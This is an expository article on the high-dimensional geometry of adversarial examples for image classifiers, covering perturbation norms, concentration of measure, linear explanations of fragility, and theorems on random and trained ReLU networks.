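# The geometry of adversarial robustness in high-dimensional input spaces

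## What is an adversarial example, and how do distance and volume behave in high dimensions?

A classifier is adversarially robust if it still gives the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Neural networks that classify images accurately usually lack this robustness. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network misclassify every picture they tried with a change that people could hardly see. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". In one demonstration, AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network of the time, labelled a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

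One family of explanations for adversarial examples is geometric. A picture is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, where distance and volume behave oddly, and this alone may put nearly every picture close to one that a network misclassifies. The question is still open. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, attacked networks at many image resolutions and found that adversarial examples get easier to make as the number of dimensions rises. They could not determine whether this happens because of how high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data or because of the networks' architecture.

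### Regions, budgets and norms

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. If each number is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the picture is a point in a unit cube whose dimension, the input dimension d, is 3,072. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small photographs in ten classes, uses this format, as do the calculations below.

A classifier labels every point of the cube, including points that look like static, so it divides the cube into regions, one for each label and each possibly in many pieces. An input's margin is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Szegedy and colleagues turned the search for that point into an optimisation problem: given a picture x and a wrong label, find the shortest change r such that x + r receives the wrong label and still lies in the cube. An exact solution is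 hard to compute for a neural network, so they used an approximate search, which may return a longer change than necessary and so can overestimate the margin but never underestimate it.

An attack also needs a limit on the size of the change, called the perturbation budget ε, and a norm to measure that size. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The points within an ℓ2 budget of x form a ball, and the points within an ℓ∞ budget form a cube. A ball and a cube of the same width are roughly alike in three dimensions, but not in high dimensions. Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, points out that the largest ball inside a cube of side 2 has radius 1, while the cube's corners lie √d from its centre in d dimensions. For d = 3,072, the corners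 are about 55.4 from the centre.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or eight brightness levels, can change every coordinate by 0.0314, for a total ℓ2 distance of 0.0314 × √3,072 = 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could make the same change, or could instead switch three coordinates from fully dark to fully bright and leave the other 3,069 alone, since √3 is 1.73. The two budgets therefore permit quite different attacks, and converting a guarantee from one norm to the other can weaken it by a factor of up to √d.

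*Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (Klartag, 2025) works out the typical distance between two random points in the cube, which gives a scale for judging the length 1.74. The squared difference in each coordinate averages 1/6, so the squared distance averages d/6 and the distance is close to √(d/6). For d = 3,072, this is √512, or about 22.6. The spread around that value does not grow with d and is about 0.24 here, so nearly all pairs of random points are between 22.1 and 23.1 apart. Changing every coordinate by eight brightness steps moves an image by 1.74, about a thirteenth of the typical distance. Photographs are very different from random points in the cube, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

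Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under every change within the budget. It is hard to measure because an attack tries only some of those changes. If the classifier mislabels 40 of 100 pictures under an attack, its robust accuracy on them is at most 60%, and a better attack may lower that bound. Only a proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction gives a figure that later attacks cannot reduce. Researchers call this certified robustness.

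One such proof uses the Lipschitz constant. A network computes a score for each label and answers with the highest, and the Lipschitz constant L is the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the input. A change of ℓ∞ size ε moves each score by at most Lε, so it can shrink the gap g between the correct label's score and the runner-up's by at most 2Lε. The label therefore stays the same as long as 2Lε is smaller than g. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives the safe radius as g/(2L) for ℓ∞ changes and g/(√2·L) for ℓ2 changes, with L taken in the matching norm. For a gap of 1 and an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 10, the safe ℓ2 radius is about 0.07.

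A large L does not prove that an adversarial example is near, because the function may be steep only elsewhere. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives a similar safe radius and also notes the objection that requiring a small Lipschitz constant may restrict too much what the network can compute.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The budget defines exactly what counts as a "small" change, but a "wrong" prediction also needs an exact definition. Let h be the classifier, c the function that gives every input its true label, x the original input and x′ the altered one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) noticed in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that papers differ in what they compare the prediction h(x′) with.

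| Definition | x′ is an adversarial example when | Can a perfect classifier have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | Yes, close to any true boundary between classes |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | No |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | Yes, close to any true boundary between classes |

The definitions coincide if the classifier is right about x and no change within the budget alters the true label. Then h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same label, so every definition compares h(x′) with that label. The second condition alone makes the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree. Both conditions nearly hold for an accurate image classifier and an invisible change, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat the definitions as almost equivalent in practice. Robust accuracy, as defined above, is the share of inputs that have no adversarial example in the corrupted-instance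 sense.

Outside that setting, the answers can differ greatly. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that read a string of random bits and answer "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists four bits, and the classifier has learned a list with those four and 96 superfluous ones. It answers "no" almost always, so it errs on about one input in 16. To change its prediction from "no" to "yes", an attacker has to set all 100 listed bits to 1, which takes about 50 flips from a random start. Causing an error takes only about two flips on average, because once the four true bits are 1, the right answer is "yes" and the classifier still answers "no". The same classifier therefore looks very robust under the prediction-change definition and very fragile under the error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues prove that, in general, the average distance to a changed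 prediction is about half the length of the classifier's list, while the average distance to an error is at most one more than the length of the shorter list.

Some theorems hold under only one definition. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses the error region, so its main results assume a classifier that already makes some mistakes and do not apply to a flawless one. Prediction-change theorems do cover flawless classifiers, but they can count correct behaviour as a failure, because the prediction should change when an input crosses a true boundary. A single paper may also switch definitions. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) introduces robust learning with the error-region formula and then defines its loss by the corrupted instance. The switch is harmless as long as the true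 label stays constant within the perturbation budget.

### Concentration of measure

The theorems that cover all classifiers at once rely on how volume concentrates in high dimensions, which is easiest to see on a sphere. Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, a point's height x₁ is its coordinate in that direction, and the equator is where x₁ = 0. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d. A typical height is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.018 for d = 3,072. Klartag shows that the heights follow a bell curve almost exactly, with an error that shrinks like 1/d. For d = 3,072, about 95% of the sphere therefore lies within two standard deviations of the equator, at heights between −0.036 and 0.036, compared with 3.6% of the surface of an ordinary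 globe.

North was an arbitrary choice, so the same holds for every equator. In a high-dimensional solid ball, most of the volume lies near the surface, not at the centre where all the equatorial planes meet. The share of the volume within t times the radius from the centre is t to the power d, so with d = 3,072 about 95% of the volume lies in the outermost thousandth of the radius. Ball illustrates the same effect with a ball of volume 1, which in this dimension has a radius of about 13.4. About 96% of its volume lies in a slab of thickness 1 through the middle, whichever way the slab faces.

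Ball also bounds the area of a polar cap, the part of the sphere above height ε. Joining the cap to the centre makes a solid cone, whose share of the ball's volume equals the cap's share of the sphere's surface area. For moderate ε the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1−ε²). Since volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, the share is at most (1−ε²)^(d/2), which is at most e^(−dε²/2). At ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the bound is about two parts in ten million.

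If we enlarge the southern hemisphere to include every point within 0.1 of it, the only points left out are those in the northern cap above a height of almost exactly 0.1. The enlarged hemisphere therefore covers all but two parts in ten million of the sphere.

A hemisphere is a tidy set, and one might hope that some cleverly shaped half of the sphere would stay away from the other half. The isoperimetric inequality rules this out. In words: among all sets that cover a given share of the sphere, a cap grows the least when one adds every point within a given distance. A ragged or scattered set has more border than a cap and spreads faster. In symbols, let σ(A) be the share of the sphere that a set A covers, A(ε) the set of all points within ε of A, and H a hemisphere. Then

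σ(A) ≥ 1/2 implies σ(A(ε)) ≥ σ(H(ε)) ≥ 1 − e^(−dε²(1−ε²/4)/2).

The left-hand inequality is Paul Lévy's theorem, and the right-hand one is Ball's cap bound. For sets smaller than half the sphere, the theorem uses a cap covering the same share of the sphere as A instead of a hemisphere. For example, a cap covering 1% of the sphere begins at height 0.042, and its neighbourhood covers 99% of the sphere once it extends down to −0.042. Any set covering 1% of the sphere therefore comes within about 0.084 of 99% of the points, whereas two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

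Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and it occurs in many spaces besides spheres. For any space with a distance and a probability distribution, the concentration function α(ε) is the largest probability that can lie farther than ε from a set with probability at least 1/2. Mahloujifar and colleagues list many families in which α(ε) falls at least as fast as k₁·e^(−k₂ε²d) for some constants k₁ and k₂, once distances are rescaled so that typical points are about 1 apart. These include the sphere, the Gaussian distribution, the solid cube, and strings of independent symbols, where distance is the number of positions at which two strings differ.

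The rescaling is easy to overlook. In the unit cube with its ordinary distances, typical points are about √(d/6) apart, and undoing the rescaling removes d from the exponent. A set with half the volume of the cube then comes within some fixed ℓ2 distance of nearly every point, whatever the dimension, while the cube around it keeps getting wider. The standard Gaussian distribution behaves in the same way and has an exact formula. The slowest-growing sets there are half-spaces, the points on one side of a flat boundary, and

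μ(A(ε)) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(A)) + ε),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. A set with 1% of the probability reaches 99% after growing by 4.65. Typical points in 3,072 dimensions lie 55.4 from the centre.

All of this depends on the distribution being spread through the space, not only on high dimension. If half the probability lies in one tight cluster and half in another far away, then in any number of dimensions the ε-neighbourhood of one cluster contains none of the other until ε is as large as the gap between them, and α(ε) stays at 1/2 until then. Whether photographs of cats and dogs resemble a sphere or a pair of clusters is an empirical question.

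### Three claims about robust classifiers

If the sphere is the better model, let A be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Then nearly every input is close to an error. That would support one of three claims in the literature about why networks are fragile, and we need evidence to distinguish between the three.

- No robust classifier exists for the data and budget in question.
- A robust classifier exists, but it needs too many training examples or too large a network.
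- A robust classifier exists at a tolerable cost, and training does not find it.

Bubeck and colleagues drew up a similar list in 2018. Theirs has four entries, because it separates tasks where the computation is intractable from tasks for which nobody has yet found the right algorithm, and its entry on resources mentions only data. They reported that the best defence at the time classified less than half of CIFAR-10 correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of around 0.01, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. A figure like that is compatible with every claim on either list, because robust accuracy measures how well a particular trained network does, not how well other networks could do.

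Proving that no robust classifier exists requires a theorem about all classifiers and a reason to think its premises hold for real images, but a single robust classifier would disprove the claim. Bubeck and colleagues suggest that the human visual system may already be one, since people seem to resist small changes to images and make few mistakes. This is some evidence, but nobody can search a person's visual system for weak points the way an attacker searches a network.

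Schmidt and colleagues studied two bell-shaped clouds of data whose centres lie about √d apart. One training example is enough to learn to separate the clouds, but separating them robustly at a fixed ℓ∞ budget takes a number of examples that grows at least as fast as √d. Bubeck and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of examples needed. If a learner faces one of N possible tasks and each has a robust classifier, that number grows only with the logarithm of N, so even 2^d possible tasks would require only on the order of d examples. Their method tries every candidate classifier and keeps the one that does best under attack on the training data. This may take exponential time, so a learner with enough data may still lack the computing power to find a robust classifier.

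An artificial task supports the claim that training misses a robust classifier. A simple linear rule solves the task in the ordinary sense, and a modest number of examples is enough to solve it robustly. Yet any method that learns only from averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs exponentially many queries to find a robust solution. This proves that training can miss a robust classifier but leaves open whether it does so with photographs.

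Much of this work uses "exists" loosely, but *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) defines it more precisely for both positive and negative results. In that paper, a robust classifier can exist even if nobody could run it in reasonable time, as long as the paper states this. For a negative result, an attacker with limited computing time must be able to find the adversarial examples, because examples that nobody can find do no damage. The concentration argument alone does not meet this standard. It proves that an error lies nearby but gives no method for finding it.

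## Why does a small chosen change succeed where large random noise fails?

Simple attacks find adversarial examples for most image networks, yet random noise many times larger than the adversarial perturbation usually doesn't change the label. Even a linear classifier behaves this way. It multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds up the products, and picks one of two labels depending on whether the total is above a threshold.

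### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far an attacker can push that total. If w is the list of weights and η the change to the input x, the total moves from w·x to w·x + w·η. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget ε does best by raising every coordinate that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every coordinate that has a negative weight by ε. Each coordinate then contributes ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the total moves by

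ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

The sum of the weights' absolute values, ‖w‖₁, is called the ℓ1 norm. If the weights have average absolute value m, the total moves by εmd, which grows with the dimension d even though no coordinate changes by more than ε.

Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each coordinate goes up or down by ε. The contributions have random signs and largely cancel. Their sum averages zero and has a typical size of ε times the ℓ2 length of w, which is εm√d if all the weights have the same magnitude. For d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the chosen change moves the total by about 96m and the random one by about 1.7m. Both changes alter every coordinate by eight brightness steps and have the same ℓ2 length, but the chosen one is about 55 (√d) times as effective. Unequal weights reduce this advantage, to about 0.8√d if they follow a bell curve.

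Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale images of digits. The attack, with ε = 0.25, raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read digits altered by that much.

Designers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network as if it were linear near the input. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, with respect to every pixel. It then moves each pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. With ε = 0.25, this single step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST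 test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

On the linear account, different classifiers often make the same mistake on the same altered picture because they learned similar weights from the same data. When this network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial digit wrong, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues also found long unbroken stretches of errors as they increased ε along the attack direction, as one would expect on the far side of a fairly flat boundary. Szegedy and colleagues had guessed instead that adversarial examples are scattered through the space like the rational numbers among the reals.

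*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the assumption that a network is linear around a picture. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces that meet at creases, and the paper reports that many of these pieces lie between a picture and its adversarial version. Attack directions also tend to cross more pieces than random directions do. This refutes exact linearity, but the number of pieces does not show how much the slope changes from one to the next. A line of a thousand short segments can still be nearly straight, and the success of a single gradient step suggests that the slope often persists far enough for the attack to work.

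### The √d ratio and its condition

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the lengths of the two kinds of change. Suppose a picture with d input values lies at distance r from a flat boundary. The shortest successful change goes straight towards the boundary and has length r. A step of length t in a random direction runs mostly parallel to the boundary, and typically moves the picture only t/√d towards or away from it. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as long as r to cross, which is about 55 times for CIFAR-10 and nearly 400 times for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

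Their theorem also covers attacks that are partly random. The attacker receives a random subspace with m dimensions and picks the shortest successful change inside it, which is about √(d/m) times longer than the shortest one overall. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the factor is ten. An attacker who controls a small random part of the space can therefore succeed with a change that may be too small to see.

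For curved boundaries, the ratio holds only if the curvature is small enough. A random step that advances by r also moves about r√(d/m) sideways. Over that distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends away by roughly r²d/(2mR), which is negligible only if R is much larger than r·d/(2m). Fawzi and colleagues define R as the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, measured where the fit is tightest, and require it to be at least 5d/m times the margin. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, R must be at least 500 times the margin. For a single random direction in CIFAR-10, it must be more than 15,000 times the margin, and even then the theorem bounds the ratio only loosely, because a single direction may run almost parallel to the boundary.

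They tested the prediction on four combinations of network and dataset, including two networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For 1,000 pictures per combination, they searched for the shortest successful change within random subspaces containing between 1% and 100% of the dimensions. The average ratio of its length to that of the shortest unrestricted change was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted √(d/m). These measurements stop at 1% of the dimensions, so they do not test single random directions. In another demonstration, they restricted the attack to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. The attack still changed a network's answer to "pineapple" with writing too faint to notice.

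The close fit suggests that the boundaries are fairly flat. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure R directly, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries. In these slices, the boundaries looked almost straight except where those of different classes meet, but each slice shows only two of the many directions in which a boundary can bend.

### From errors in noise to the distance of the boundary

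If a boundary is flat, the error rate in random noise is enough to calculate how far away it is. Add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of a picture. Only the part of the noise that points at the boundary matters, and that part is itself a bell-curve variable with standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. If a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, then

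margin = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the bell-curve probability defined earlier. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, which is 0.17 in three dimensions but 5.54 in 3,072. In CIFAR-10, noise 24 times longer than the margin therefore leaves the answer unchanged 99 times out of 100.

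To test whether real networks follow this formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate for each test picture. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps while staying within a set distance of the original picture. The five networks included ordinary ones, ones trained on noisy pictures, and one trained on adversarial examples. Most results lay close to the line for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than predicted. Each plotted value is a median over a group of 50 pictures, so the plot doesn't show how individual pictures varied. It also doesn't show margins larger than 1, because the search stopped at that distance.

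The formula can be much less accurate for individual pictures. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024, a tenth of the distance predicted for "miniature poodle".

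Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect for networks that make errors in noise. Eliminating these examples would then require extremely low error rates in noise. For a flat boundary to be at a distance of 5 from an input, errors at σ = 0.6 would have to be rarer than one in 10¹⁵. This relation between error rate and distance may not hold if the boundary is not flat, as with one adversarially trained MNIST network. It resisted small ℓ∞ changes, apparently by rounding pixels towards black or white, but classified only 78.2% of digits correctly in noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

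### What random testing misses

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call this combination of resistance to noise and weakness to attack "apparent stability". They trained networks to distinguish pairs of classes and used gradients to attack each picture. Whenever an attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random changes with lengths up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the attack. They also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, at ten times the length. The table gives results on test pictures, as medians over class pairs for the first three datasets. GTSRB contains pictures of German traffic signs.

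| Data | Input dimension | Pictures with a successful attack | Of these, changed by noise up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

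Random noise often fails here, but less often than expected for a flat boundary at the distance the attack found. With such a boundary, trying 2,000 random changes per picture, each ten times that distance in length, would flip only about three CIFAR-10 pictures in 100,000. In the experiment, 41% flipped. The attack may have overestimated the distance, since it recorded the shortest successful step in one direction and a shorter route may have existed. If it overestimated by the same factor for every picture, a factor of 1.6 would account for the 41%. The boundary may also bend towards the picture in other directions.

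Sutton and colleagues first consider one picture near a flat boundary. If the noise is a fixed number of times longer than the margin, the chance that it crosses the boundary falls exponentially with the dimension. They then extend this result to general data distributions and gently curved boundaries. They also construct a case where the effect disappears because typical pictures lie closer and closer to the boundary as the dimension rises, so random noise keeps a fixed chance of crossing it. A margin that is small but does not shrink toward zero is therefore enough for random tests to miss the weakness.

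Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, proves a similar result for networks with many layers. The paper's "local robustness" is the probability that a uniformly random change of length r leaves the label the same. It concerns noise, and a network can score close to 1 while having an adversarial example well within r. For a network with n units in total, the bound is

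local robustness ≥ 1 − n·e^(−a²d/(2r²)),

where a is the distance from the input to the nearest crease or decision boundary. With 10,000 units, d = 3,072 and noise ten times longer than a, the label survives with a probability of at least 99.8%. With noise twenty times longer, the right-hand side is negative and the bound guarantees nothing.

The bound has two limitations for practical networks. The distance a is measured to the nearest crease, which may be much closer than the decision boundary if many linear pieces lie in between. The benefit of high dimension also depends on keeping the total length of the noise fixed, so that each pixel gets less noise as the resolution rises. If each pixel instead gets noise of a fixed standard deviation σ, then r = σ√d and the exponent becomes −a²/(2σ²), which does not depend on the dimension. The same is true of the formula that Ford and colleagues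 use.

The same proof also counts against the comparison with rational numbers, because almost no inputs lie exactly on a crease or boundary, and every other input has a small ball around it in which the label never changes.

### Why larger pictures have larger gradients

The linear calculation suggests that higher resolution makes a network easier to attack, but how much easier depends on how the weights change with the number of inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) replaces the weights w with the gradient of the loss. For a small ℓ∞ limit ε on the perturbation, the best attack raises the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. This first-order approximation ignores any change in the gradient between the original and perturbed inputs.

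Goodfellow and colleagues kept the average weight fixed, which makes the effect proportional to d. In practice, engineers start training with random weights that are smaller when a unit has more inputs, so that signals neither grow nor shrink too much as they pass through the layers. For a unit connected to d pixels, a typical weight has size 1/√d. Summing the absolute values of all d weights gives an ℓ1 norm of about √d.

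Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth occurs in deep ReLU networks before training. A pixel influences the output along many paths, and each path multiplies several random weights. Wider layers have more paths but smaller weights, and these effects cancel, leaving a gradient of about 1/√d per pixel. The number and type of layers hardly matter. The proof covers fully connected networks and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the image, but not residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers.

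They then checked whether the growth persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. From 32 to 256, d grows 64-fold and √d eightfold. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d. Attacks that changed each pixel by about a fifth of a brightness step succeeded more often on the larger pictures, while ordinary accuracy stayed the same.

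Copying pixels adds no information and leaves the ℓ∞ distances between pictures unchanged, so the data cannot explain the extra fragility. A network could average each block of copied pixels and then classify the resulting small picture. If each pixel changes by at most ε, each average also changes by at most ε, so this network would be exactly as robust as one trained on the small pictures. A more robust classifier therefore existed for this task, but ordinary training did not find it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could not determine the cause of the fragility in their own experiments, but here it lies in the networks and their training.

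The growth weakened and eventually disappeared as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained more strongly against PGD attacks, but by then accuracy on ordinary images had begun to fall. Average pooling, which replaces a group of values with their mean, should also help, because a mean over k values gives each one a weight of 1/k instead of a random weight of about 1/√k. If average pooling alone shrinks the image to one value per channel, the theory predicts that the gradient norm at the start of training does not depend on d. Trained CIFAR-10 networks with average pooling were more robust than others of similar accuracy, but training made their gradients about ten times larger than predicted, so much of the vulnerability remained.

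### Adversarial examples before any training

The same calculation suggests that a network with random weights already has adversarial examples. Suppose the network has one output, whose sign decides the label, and the input's coordinates have a typical size of 1. With the usual random weights, the output is also of size about 1, and its gradient has an ℓ2 length of about 1 in any dimension. A step of length about 1 in the direction that moves the output fastest toward the opposite sign should therefore flip the label. The input has length about √d, so the relative size of the step is about 1/√d, or 1.8% for d = 3,072.

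A step along the gradient works only if the gradient stays roughly the same during the step, and a ReLU network's gradient can change abruptly wherever a ReLU switches on or off. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Shacham (2020) studied an attacker who follows the gradient continuously and adjusts to each change. They proved that for any fixed input and most choices of random weights, a change of small ℓ2 length flips the label. Their proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before, a condition few practical networks satisfy, but they conjectured that the result holds without it.

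*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett et al., 2021) removed most of that restriction. Its theorem allows layers of widely varying widths, as long as the number of layers is fixed and each layer's width is at most polynomial in any other's. It shows that such a network is nearly linear at the scale of the attack, and that the deviation shrinks as the layers get wider. This answers the objection about linear pieces for random networks, because the gradient may jump many times along the way without the function bending much overall. Later work, including *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), studies the same question for convolutional networks.

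These theorems use the prediction-change definition because a random network's predictions are not expected to be correct. They prove that networks with ordinary architectures are fragile before training, and that an attacker can find the weakness by following the gradient. The theorems do not carry over to trained networks, because training moves the weights away from the random distribution that the proofs assume. The best evidence that trained networks keep some of this behaviour comes from the resolution tests, where the gradients still grew with √d after training.

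## Must every classifier that makes some errors have an error close to most inputs?

Unlike the theorems about random networks, another group of theorems makes assumptions only about the data, not the classifier. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and a classifier errs on 1% of them. By the isoperimetric inequality, nearly every point on the sphere is then close to an error, whatever shape the set of errors has.

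The argument would hold even for a network that nobody has built yet, provided that the inputs are spread out in this way.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed a dataset that meets the assumption exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point came from. Most of the experiments used 500 dimensions.

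Their theorem limits the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error on that sphere. If the classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, and μ is at most 1/2, then

average distance to an error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d.

Errors that cover a given share of the sphere are farthest from a random point, on average, when they form a single cap. Heights on the sphere follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d, so a cap covering a share μ begins at height Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d. The average point is on the equator, at height zero, so it is about that far from the cap. The formal theorem leaves a constant factor open, but Gilmer and colleagues measured the distances from a million random points to caps and found that the formula was accurate.

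In 500 dimensions, √d is 22.4. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the average distance to an error is at most about 0.10. For an error rate of one in ten million, Φ⁻¹ is 5.20 and the limit is about 0.23. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore only slightly more than doubles the limit, on a sphere where two random points are about 1.41 apart. When errors are already rare, doubling the limit again requires reducing the error rate to roughly its fourth power.

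A real network could do much worse than this limit if its errors were scattered. To test whether this happens, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three architectures, five training set sizes and four random starts for each combination. Two of the architectures were ReLU networks, one with two hidden layers and one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. The third was a "quadratic network", which has a single hidden layer and squares its values instead of applying ReLUs. The training sets ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply of new points.

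At several moments during training, the researchers estimated each network's error rate from a million random points. They also estimated the distance to the nearest error by running PGD from 100 points on the inner sphere, keeping every step on the sphere. The measured distances were all close to the largest possible for the network's error rate. A few were slightly larger, which can happen because PGD may miss the nearest error. On this dataset, then, a defence can barely push errors farther away without also making them rarer.

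This comparison includes only networks whose error rates were high enough to measure with a million points. In a more accurate network, errors were closer to typical inputs than the formula requires. After training on 50 million points, the smaller ReLU network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but the attack still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18. The network's true error rate is very probably below 3 in 10 million, and for rates that low the formula permits an average distance of at least 0.22.

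These errors are hard to find by random testing. In a two-dimensional slice through the centre along random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle between the two spheres, but in a slice along two directions found by the attack, the network misclassified the whole outer circle. With the same training procedure, the attack found errors at an average distance of about 0.7 in 100 dimensions. It found none in fewer than 100 dimensions, though it may have missed some.

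The quadratic network shows how a classifier can be almost always right and still have errors near every input. Its boundary is an ellipsoid. In suitably rotated coordinates z, it answers "outer" when

a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1.

The classifier makes no errors on the inner sphere if no coefficient is above 1, and none on the outer sphere if no coefficient is below 1/1.3² (about 0.59). A typical point has its length spread over all 500 axes, so for a point on the inner sphere, the weighted sum of its squared coordinates is close to the average of the coefficients, and coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. A network trained on a million points made no errors in 20 million random tests, although most of its coefficients were outside the correct range (325 of the 500 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a caption). To cause an error, an attacker only has to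 move the point towards one of the axes whose coefficient is outside that range.

With 50 million training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the correct range and the network had no errors on either sphere. But when Gilmer and colleagues started a network from a perfect solution and continued training, its average loss fell and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. The loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and moving some coefficients out of range can increase that confidence. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial robustness, remarks that a person would not need a million examples to notice that every input has length 1 or 1.3.

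### From spheres to other concentrated distributions

The spheres theorem depends on knowing which set grows most slowly. Mahloujifar and colleagues removed this requirement with a two-step proof that uses only the concentration function α(b). This function is the largest possible probability that an input lies farther than b from a set with probability at least one half.

1. Suppose the error rate μ is greater than α(b₁). Then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. If they did not, the inputs farther than b₁ from every error would make up at least half the probability, and all but α(b₁) of the probability would lie within b₁ of them. The errors have more probability than α(b₁), so at least one error would be within b₁ of an input that is supposed to be farther than b₁ from every error. This is a contradiction.
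2. The inputs within b₁ of an error now form a set with more than half the probability. Enlarging that set by a further b₂ covers all but α(b₂) of the inputs.

The proof gives explicit numbers for normal Lévy families, the name for the spaces mentioned earlier in which α(b) is at most k₁·e^(−k₂b²d). All but a share γ of inputs then have an error within b if

b > (√ln(k₁/μ) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂d).

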